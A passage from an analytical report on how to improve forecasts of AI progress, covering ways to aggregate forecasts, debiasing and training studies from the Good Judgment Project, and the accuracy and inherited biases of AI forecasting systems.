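|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | All | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football | Best on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections | All | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections | Self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Elections | Best on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |

The rule helped slightly among people who had demonstrated knowledge of the subject, but did harm among people who only claimed to have it. Even its best result in the elections was only three or four more races predicted correctly.

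A separate study of football predictions first appeared to favour the rule, but the results contained a coding error. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi) reports that the rule got 170 of 256 games right, which it describes as slightly worse than the majority choice. In one game, only 22% of participants picked the Cleveland Browns, but the group had expected 20% to do so. Because of that small difference, the rule overturned a large majority and chose the Browns, who lost.

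The "surprisingly popular" rule could select a correct minority view on AI, depending on how much support the minority expects. To apply it to the five forecasters, we have to turn their probabilities into votes, for example on whether the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. Two vote yes and three vote no. Suppose the three sceptics expect 10% of the group to vote yes. If the other two expect 60%, the average prediction is 30%, and the rule selects "yes" because the actual share, 40%, is higher. If they expect 90%, the average prediction is 42% and the rule selects "no". The more the worried forecasters overestimate support for their own view, as they did in the 2022 tournament, the more likely the rule is to reject that view.

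Who takes part in a survey can also determine the result. In Caviola and Saad's survey, AI specialists underestimated their colleagues' median and forecasters overestimated theirs, so the rule would tend to favour an early arrival of digital minds when applied to the specialists but not when applied to the forecasters. If the specialists' answers were surprising only because the survey attracted unusual specialists, the surprise is not evidence about digital minds.

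The theory behind the rule guarantees only the answer best supported by the respondents' evidence, and only if they understand how people would vote in each possible world. The rule works in the Harrisburg example because the minority knows a fact that the majority lacks. It could work for AI if, say, employees of a leading lab had seen an unreleased model. It is much less promising when both camps know the same facts and each thinks the other misreads them. A committed respondent could also cheat by predicting little support for their own answer, which would make that answer look surprisingly popular.

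### Weighting people by their track record

Another way to favour whoever is right is to give more weight to people with better records. Baret and colleagues describe an established method in which organisers test each expert on questions with known answers and weight the expert's other judgements by the results. They note that valid weights are hard to obtain and that the process may alienate the experts.

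For AI, the difficulty is choosing a record that bears on the question. Suppose the three low forecasters in the example have the superforecasters' record from the 2022 tournament, and the two high ones have the AI experts' record. We could weight each person by the probability their group gave to what happened. The answer then depends on which outcomes we count, and how:

| Record | Weight of each high forecaster (low forecasters = 1) | Weighted mean |
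|---|---|---|
| Four AI outcomes, treated as independent | 65 | 39% |
| Four AI outcomes, treated as one | About 3 | 27% |
| All 38 questions | About 1 | 17% |

Weighting forecasters by their track record in geopolitics would favour the superforecasters. If this doubled the weight of the three low forecasters, the mean would fall to 11%. Someone with a strong prior can find a defensible track record that supports that prior, just as they can with reference classes. Choosing the questions and the weighting formula before any outcomes are known would help prevent this.

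Weighting forecasters by their short-range accuracy across the whole tournament would probably have changed its forecasts of long-range risk very little, because that accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about those risks. Metaculus's performance weighting had mixed results on AI questions.

Tailoring a correction to each forecaster may not add much. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) found that correcting everyone's forecasts for miscalibration in the same way, then averaging their log-odds, improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging. A version that allowed for differences between forecasters improved it by 28.2%, but beat simple averaging on slightly fewer problems. Even a shared correction has to be fitted to resolved questions, which are scarce for advanced AI.

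### Exchange within a single camp

Organisers can also let people see one another's estimates before combining them. In 2019, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola tested whether this makes one-sided groups more biased, using groups of only Republicans or only Democrats.

In an experiment described by Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, 1,120 participants answered factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, such as the unemployment rate under Barack Obama. They then twice saw the average answer of others in their own party and could revise their own, giving three estimates each. Individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). The two parties' answers also moved closer together, though neither party saw the other's.

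The gain for individuals could be misleading on its own. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) gives the relevant identity:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the variance of their estimates. Suppose the right answer for the five forecasters is 10%. In squared percentage points, their average individual error is 445, their diversity is 399, and the error of their mean is 46. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the average individual error falls to 146 and diversity to 100. Individuals look far more accurate, but the error of the mean is still 46.

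In the partisan groups, however, the means improved. Chuang and colleagues calculate that a group's error fell on average by about 33% of the true value. They attribute this to people with accurate first estimates, who tended to revise less than others equally far from their peers' estimates. The larger revisions by less accurate people moved the mean towards the truth.

This doesn't happen in every group. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of exchange depends on both how the initial estimates are distributed and how centralised the network is, meaning how far a few people influence everyone else. Becker points out that the participants in the partisan study were motivated to be accurate, and that a group that wants to stir up controversy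 might behave differently.

The same process could help or harm a group of people forecasting AI, depending on why some of them don't change their forecasts. If the three sceptics in the example keep their forecasts and the other two move halfway to the mean, the average falls from 16.8% to 12.2%. If the sceptics move instead, it rises to 21.4%. On the partisan questions, the people who moved least tended to be closer to the truth. On AI, people may hold to their forecasts because they have a strong prior, and the average would then move towards the forecasts of the most stubborn members whether or not they were right.

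## Training and feedback for forecasters

Some researchers have tried to improve the forecasters themselves, because formulas for combining forecasts can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Tetlock and competed in the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

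### What an hour of training achieved

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years and 199 questions. In the first year, the researchers split 1,593 people into nine groups of about 177. A third of the groups took a 45-minute course in probability, a third took a course in building scenarios, and the rest had no training.

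The probability course taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and extend existing trends. It also warned them about overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglecting base rates. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and warned them against predicting too much change.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the experiment, during which the training never took more than an hour. These are the results for people who worked alone. The first year's figures are for the probability course, and the Brier scores use the 0-to-2 scale.

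| Year | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

The trained groups were still ahead at the end of each forecasting year, eight to ten months after the course. That is a large benefit from an hour of training. However, Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the groups they compared may have differed in ways other than training.

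Working in a team helped more than training did. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning on a website, and they had extra instruction in how to do this well. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together, a step they call tracking. The table shows second-year Brier scores for forecasts made at different points in a question's life.

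| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The researchers chose the superforecasters for their accuracy, so the superforecasters' lead doesn't cleanly measure the effect of tracking. To isolate that effect, the researchers would have had to leave some equally good forecasters in ordinary teams. But if the superforecasters had reached the top by luck, they would have fallen back towards the average in their second year, and they didn't.

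Training improved both calibration and discrimination. Every group in the tournament was overconfident, but untrained people were more overconfident than trained ones. The worst errors came from people being certain too early. When people gave an outcome a 100% probability in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attribute to a failure to update.

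### Bias, information and noise

A training course can improve forecasters' scores without changing the direction of their bias. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model for separating the two effects.

Imagine adding up every signal, past and future, that bears on an event. Call the total Z\*, and say that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster sees only some of the signals, mixes in irrelevant ones, and arrives at a reading Z. The model then defines three quantities:

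- Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z\*.
- Information is the covariance of Z and Z\*, or how far the reading moves with the truth.
- Noise is the variance of Z that remains after subtracting that covariance.

Before any toss, the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads is 25%. A forecaster who has seen the first toss will say 0% or 50%, depending on the result, and that variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before any toss, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes a toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise.

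Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Untrained people's readings were centred as if change happened about 33% of the time, and the figure was still about 33% after training.

The next table shows the model's estimates of how much each cause contributed to each fall in the Brier score. The three effects interact, so the researchers averaged each effect's contribution over every order in which the effects could be added.

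| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Training teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 33.3% |

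For people working alone, almost nine tenths of the improvement in accuracy from training came from reduced noise. Removing all their bias would have lowered their Brier score by about 33%, but the reduction in bias from training lowered it by less than 1%. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. Superforecasters seem to be much less biased, but the estimate is very uncertain.

This is discouraging if strong priors have made forecasters lean the same way on AI, because the course failed to correct a shared lean. But the model defines bias narrowly, as a single figure for each group. If half the group leans high and half leans low, the group has no bias and the disagreement counts as noise. A lean on only one subject, such as AI, would also look mostly like noise in a set of questions about everything from bond yields to Ebola. Some of the noise that training removed may therefore have been individual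 prejudice.

Overconfidence also counts as noise in the model, because random error pushes good forecasts too far from the base rate. This explains how the same course could reduce overconfidence but barely change bias. Training might stop a committed forecaster from saying 99% when they should say 85%, but it would be less likely to help a whole profession that underestimates how fast AI will progress.

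### Considering the opposite

Another approach tries to change how people handle evidence they don't like. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Encouraging people to consider the opposite corrected their judgements more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This may be because biased people already believe they are being fair. A sceptic could apply the technique to a benchmark result by asking whether they would have found the same faults in the test if the model had failed it.

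Later tests have had mixed results. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment in which people rated a supplier after seeing a high initial figure. Considering the opposite lowered their rating of the supplier's costs by 0.33 standard deviations and the chance they gave of using it again from 73.5% to 68.2%. It had no detectable effect on their rating of the supplier's service. Both reductions reach the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided test.

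It is also unclear whether people carry the habit over to new problems. *‘Consider the Opposite’* (van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020), a preregistered study of teaching the technique with different kinds of feedback, found no differences between the groups on problems that required transfer. In Sellier (2019), however, people were given a business case as a disguised test, and those who had already taken a broader debiasing course were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. The form of the teaching may matter. Scimex's *Change my mind* describes a review of 53 studies with 10,941 participants, in which practice with feedback worked better than lessons that only explained what bias is.

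*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered failures to replicate a related finding, that people become less extreme when they have to explain how a policy would work. Each study had between 306 and 405 participants. Asking a worried forecaster to explain step by step how AI would cause a catastrophe may therefore do little to moderate their forecast.

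When considering the opposite works, it may work for the wrong reason. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may settle on a judgment midway between two stories, or may feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. Either would help an overconfident forecaster but harm one whose extreme probability was right. For example, if an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster moves from 1% to 25% after imagining the opposite case, their expected Brier score becomes nearly seven times as bad.

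### Open-mindedness as a trait and an instruction

Actively open-minded thinking is psychologists' term for a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously. Findings from the tournament are mixed on how well this trait predicts accuracy. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) lists open-mindedness among the main predictors in a sample of 743 people over the first two years. But Chang and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with accuracy in each of the four years and found coefficients from 0 to −0.05. A negative coefficient means that higher scores went with better forecasts. None of the coefficients was statistically significant, whereas skill with numbers predicted accuracy every year.

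The two samples differed because Chang and colleagues kept only active forecasters who worked alone. People who volunteer for a tournament where they regularly learn how wrong they were may also be unusually open-minded, which would leave little variation in open-mindedness to measure. Questionnaires are also limited because a person can sincerely value open-mindedness and still refuse to apply it to AI.

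Some indirect evidence suggests that telling forecasters to be open-minded helps. The project told its teams to be actively open-minded and to engage with contrary arguments, and those teams reduced bias. But team members also saw one another's forecasts, shared information and had reputations to protect, so the instruction might have contributed a lot or nothing. The 2022 tournament on existential risk also used teams, and months of argument hardly changed their views on AI.

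### The case against base-rate training

The Good Judgment course may have taught habits that make AI forecasts worse. It told people to start from how often similar events had happened, and it led them to revise their forecasts by smaller amounts. These habits suited the tournament, where the status quo usually held and most people expected too much change.

Suppose a forecaster has learned that change happens on about 20% of questions and then sees a clue that doubles the odds, so they should say 33%. If they move to a subject where change happens half the time but keep the old starting point, they will still say 33% after a clue of the same strength, when the right answer is 67%. They will keep underestimating change even though they update correctly on the evidence.

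Selection could have the same effect without any teaching. The first 60 superforecasters included five people from each of the 12 first-year groups, so only a third came from groups that had taken the probability course. All of them had done well on questions where change was rare, and selecting people for that success favours those who expect little to happen. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the domain experts did.

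The habit of expecting little change helps forecasters on most questions but hurts them when change does come, as one question in the original tournament shows. It asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of 15% and 19%, respectively, would earn about the same scores. This doesn't prove that the teams were wrong, since events with a 15% chance do happen.

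The argument for base rates is that confident stories about change are usually wrong. Chang and colleagues give the example of American intelligence, which stated with high confidence in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They count about 13% of all countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, as having had such weapons. Those figures couldn't settle whether Iraq had them, but they should have made analysts ask whether their evidence was strong enough to justify moving from 17% to near-certainty. The same caution would have helped the climate experts in the 2022 tournament, who expected far too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture.

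The training also taught people to extend trends, so it need not produce low AI forecasts. Forecasters who instead started from a benchmark's current score, or from how slowly most technologies spread, made that choice themselves. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts were unusually accurate when forecasters said they had used comparison classes, but the forecasters decided when to use them, and probably did so on questions with an obvious class.

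### A superforecaster's reasoning about AI

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, explained two of his AI forecasts to the Forecasting Research Institute. In one, he put the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

The 2% came mainly from how Mayland interpreted "solved", rather than from a judgment about the mathematics. Mayland took it to require recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025.

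For 2030, his interviewer suggested a base rate of about one solution every 25 years, because one problem had been solved since the prizes began in 2000. Mayland thought the rate was lower, since the problems were about a century old on average. He wasn't sure how much weight to give AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he gave it considerable weight.

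Mayland's forecast of 40% was about twice the median of 20% among both experts and superforecasters. At a base rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one in the next five years is about 18%, so the typical panellist's forecast was almost the same as the base rate alone would give. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about 20 months after Hassabis's remark. Mayland's forecast was better because he started from the base rate and then moved far from it in response to a piece of evidence.

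One experienced superforecaster's forecast was well above the experts' median, and superforecasters as a group were level with the experts. This weakens the theory that superforecasters' habits caused the AI errors. At least on this question, people without a record in geopolitical forecasting also relied too heavily on the past.

Mayland's other forecast fits the theory better. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and he expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, which is equivalent to the share doubling every year. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland argues that AI's abilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because each city has its own regulations and somebody has to build the cars. If he is right, the caution that looks like a bias in his mathematics forecast will have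 kept him from overestimating how fast self-driving cars spread.

He also performs a "pre-mortem", imagining that his forecast has failed and asking why. This is a way of considering the opposite, since the forecast could be too high or too low. For the Millennium question, he judged that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. Unless the 40% already allowed for this, he had reason to raise it immediately.

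### Testing debiasing on AI forecasts

The Good Judgment trials used geopolitical and economic questions, and the studies of considering the opposite used social issues, personality judgements and business problems. None tested debiasing on AI forecasts, so any claim that training would help or harm those forecasts is an extrapolation.

A direct trial would be feasible. It could teach one group of forecasters to start from base rates and another to start from recent trends. The smaller gains from the Good Judgment course were about 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need about 350 people, split evenly between the two groups. That is slightly more than the 339 experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

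The harder problem is that the outcomes of AI questions are correlated. A course that raised people's forecasts would appear to help in a year of fast progress and to hurt in a slow one. Researchers would have to run the trial over several years or include technologies that progress at different speeds.

### Feedback for someone with a strong prior

Participants in the Good Judgment tournament could see their own Brier scores and a leaderboard. They don't seem to have learned much from this feedback alone from one year to the next. In the second year, untrained veterans scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did slightly worse than the newcomers, at 0.36 against 0.33.

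A Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster's probabilities tend to be too high or too low, and a forecast can score well for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's beliefs about AI. On Mayland's reading of the rules, his 2% for 2027 will get a nearly perfect score, because a proof published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. A sceptic who gave 2% because they thought AI was hopeless at mathematics would get the same score and learn nothing about whether that belief was right.

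Someone with a strong prior needs feedback on how much they update, which requires a record made before the result is known. Suppose that in 2025 a sceptic gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance. They write down that AI has a 40% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 if AGI is coming by then, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule then fixes what they should believe afterwards:

| Result by the end of 2026 | Likelihood ratio | Forecast of AGI by 2035 |
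|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem | 8 | 47% |
| AI doesn't | 0.63 | 6.6% |

If AI solves one and the sceptic moves only to 15%, they have made 22% of the update they committed to, measured in log-odds. That is close to the 19% that Tetlock found among hedgehogs after a wrong forecast. The sceptic may have a good reason, such as a proof that relied on a method with no use elsewhere. To keep such reasons from becoming excuses, they should also write down in advance which kinds of solution would count for less. One shortfall is weak evidence of bias, but if they fall short whenever the evidence points towards early AGI and update in full when it doesn't, they are protecting their prior.

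The record also produces a forecast that can be scored soon. The sceptic's numbers imply an 8.5% chance that AI solves a problem by the end of 2026 (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%). If events with implied chances like this keep happening far more often than forecast, the prior or the likelihoods are wrong, and forecasters can learn this before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

A sceptic could avoid the test by writing 5% in both cases, so that no result would change their mind. But they would then have to accept that AI's failure to solve a problem is no evidence for their view either, and they would still have to defend the 5% forecast. The same applies to an enthusiast who writes 40% in both cases. Ideally, someone from the other camp would choose the questions, since people with strong priors may pick events they expect to confirm their views.

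## AI systems as forecasters of AI progress

Even without a career or reputation tied to a view of AI, an AI system can start from a strong prior, as human forecasters can, because it learned about the world from what people wrote.

Most AI forecasters are language models such as ChatGPT or Claude, run inside a program that guides them through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander asked one built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

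### How accurate AI forecasters are

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often need judgement about one-off events.

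The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their accuracy to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, since teams did better than individuals in the randomised trials. *Not So Fast* also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A system that copies prices can match a crowd's accuracy without forecasting independently, and it will repeat the crowd's mistakes about AI.

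Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots each season. On yes-or-no questions, its head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the bots' and the professionals' log scores. A bot score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus published the scores up to spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest season. The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935.

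| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer result is close to a tie, but the data are also consistent with a modest lead for either side. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

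AI forecasters seem weaker at conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters. The weakness at conditional questions matters for AI risk because cruxes and conditional trees consist entirely of them.

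### The exception for AI progress

Alexander calls AI a forecasting "anomaly". He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result had solved one.

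A 5% forecast for something that happens has a log score of −3.0. Human expert panels had also given low forecasts, but in 2025 or earlier. The 5% forecast came only months before the proof, when forecasters could see much more of the evidence.

Extending a trend is a standard forecasting technique, and it has worked fairly well for AI. This counts against Alexander's first explanation, that techniques that work in every other field break down for AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people forecast AI's abilities successfully by taking steady exponential trends seriously, even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, which correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, though most of its political and cultural forecasts failed. The success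 of trend extrapolation suggests that forecasters who misjudged AI's abilities used the wrong technique, perhaps base rates from slower fields.

Alexander reports that some experts disagree that there is a problem. There is a good argument for their view: events with a 5% chance do happen, the misses are correlated, and a forecaster with no opinions about AI would have made a similar error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines models' results on many tests into a single scale of ability, finds that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. All the models that advanced the frontier after that date were reasoning models, a new type that works through a problem at length before answering. A speedup in progress can explain a miss without any bias.

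That argument gets weaker each time the error recurs. If the medians are well calibrated, the chance that most results beat them three years in a row is only about one in eight. Forecasters can also learn from a fast year. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes that made his earlier forecasts too low, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Showing that the anomaly is real would require scoring AI forecasters on a large set of AI questions chosen in advance, and comparing their errors with those on equally hard questions from other fields.

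Even an accurate AI forecaster may not persuade someone with a strong prior. Alexander's allies are working towards a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. When he asked two AI systems how likely such a treaty was, they gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range of things they forecast well, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time they challenged his worldview. He had some justification, because AI experts have outperformed superforecasters on questions about AI.

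### Forecasts of scientific advances

Wu, Lu and colleagues ran a larger test of how AI systems forecast progress in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), using questions based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Six models had to judge whether an advance would happen, pick the method that would achieve it, propose a method themselves, and predict the date.

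The models were good at picking methods. The best, GPT-5.4, chose correctly from four options 79% of the time. But none reached 53% accuracy in predicting whether an advance would happen, although answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Wu and colleagues also found substantial overconfidence, and all six models predicted dates that were too late on average.

| Model | End of training data | Average error in predicted date |
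|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4.9 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 35.9 months late |

One question concerned a drug that would strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029, but the result appeared in December 2025. When asked whether the result would appear by December 2025, the model answered no, citing the low base rate for such an exact finding. It then answered yes to a false, altered version of the claim.

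Selection could explain much of why the predicted dates were late, although the pattern looks like the conservatism in AI forecasts. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, which creates the same problem as with questions that resolve early. Suppose 100 advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, and a forecaster correctly gives two years as the median for each. After two years, about 50 have arrived, at an average of 12 months. If we score only those, this calibrated forecaster looks a year late. The dates are weak evidence of bias. Llama 3.3, the weakest model at picking methods, came closest on dates, so a model may score well on dates mostly by guessing that things will happen soon.

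The poor results on whether advances would happen don't have this flaw, because those questions included false versions. But the questions often depended on narrow details of a single paper, whereas questions about AI progress usually concern broad trends. The models also answered without the research programs that the best AI forecasters use. When Wu and colleagues let models search for information from before their training cutoff (the date their training data ends), the answers improved, but large errors remained.

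### Errors that models share

If different models made different mistakes, averaging their forecasts would cancel out many of the errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models' mistakes differ by giving 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2026. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

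By the earlier formula for correlated questions, three models with that correlation count as only about 1.2 independent ones. This would help explain why large groups of bots do poorly on Metaculus. In summer 2026, combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08, far below the top ten's −0.26.

The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how similarly the models forecast. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have errors with a correlation of 1, despite having no bias in common. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on these same questions.

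Spiro then looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Metaculus's community forecast tended to move towards the models' later forecasts. Most of this was movement towards the correct answer. After allowing for that, the community moved about 0.2 percentage points towards the models' forecasts for every 10 points of difference, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

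This result can't rule out influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when few people can have been relying on ChatGPT for forecasts. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy these models' forecasts, because their own were much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. Today's systems are far better, so people who consult them have more reason to copy their forecasts.

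It is more plausible that human forecasters' biases influenced the models. Spiro compared average errors across five subject areas and found that the models' errors closely matched those of human forecasters before ChatGPT (r = 0.87). On technology questions, both gave probabilities about 25 percentage points too high. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training data. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers five subjects and only 16 technology questions from before ChatGPT, and shared outcomes inflate this correlation too.

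The error in the technology forecasts is also in the opposite direction from the error in the AI forecasts, which have been too low. Inherited bias could explain both if people write too optimistically about technology in general and too cautiously about AI's abilities. But because inherited bias could explain errors in either direction, it needs a more direct test.

### Priors inherited from training text

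A language model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, and AI progresses quickly in those months. This could make the model's forecasts of AI progress too low in two ways.

The first is missing facts. Suppose a benchmark score was 20% when the training data ended a year ago, and the odds of a correct answer triple every year. The score is now 43% and will be 69% a year from now. A model that uses 20% as the current score will forecast 43% for next year, which is 26 points too low, even though its estimate of the trend is exactly right.

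The second is inherited opinion. Most of what people wrote about AI before the cutoff assumed slower progress than occurred, including expert surveys that gave dates around 2060. A model might absorb this as a prior and still give it too much weight after reading the latest news. A search tool can supply missing facts but won't necessarily correct the prior.

There is some evidence that language models lack facts about newer AI systems. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) asked language models to judge how well named AI systems would do on a benchmark. They put 77–80% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They did less well with systems released after their training cutoff, though still better than ranking by release date. This drop shows that their knowledge of AI goes out of date, but it doesn't show that they underestimate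 newer systems.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the cutoff is not the full explanation. They could test four models on advances from both before and after it, and each model's accuracy in predicting whether an advance would happen differed by at most five percentage points between the two periods. The models were even worse at dating advances from before the cutoff, which they might have read about, than at dating later ones.

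AI systems' low forecasts may also have causes other than training text. Some systems may copy market prices, and others follow instructions to be conservative. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". The sceptics in the 2023 project started from nearly the same assumption.

Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

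| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Give the model a full, current summary of AI progress | Forecasts rise |
| Inherited opinion | Train on text up to a later date, but supply the same summary | Forecasts still rise with the later date |
| Cautious instructions | Remove the advice about the status quo | Forecasts rise |
| Copied prices | Hide market and community forecasts | Forecasts move away from the crowd's |

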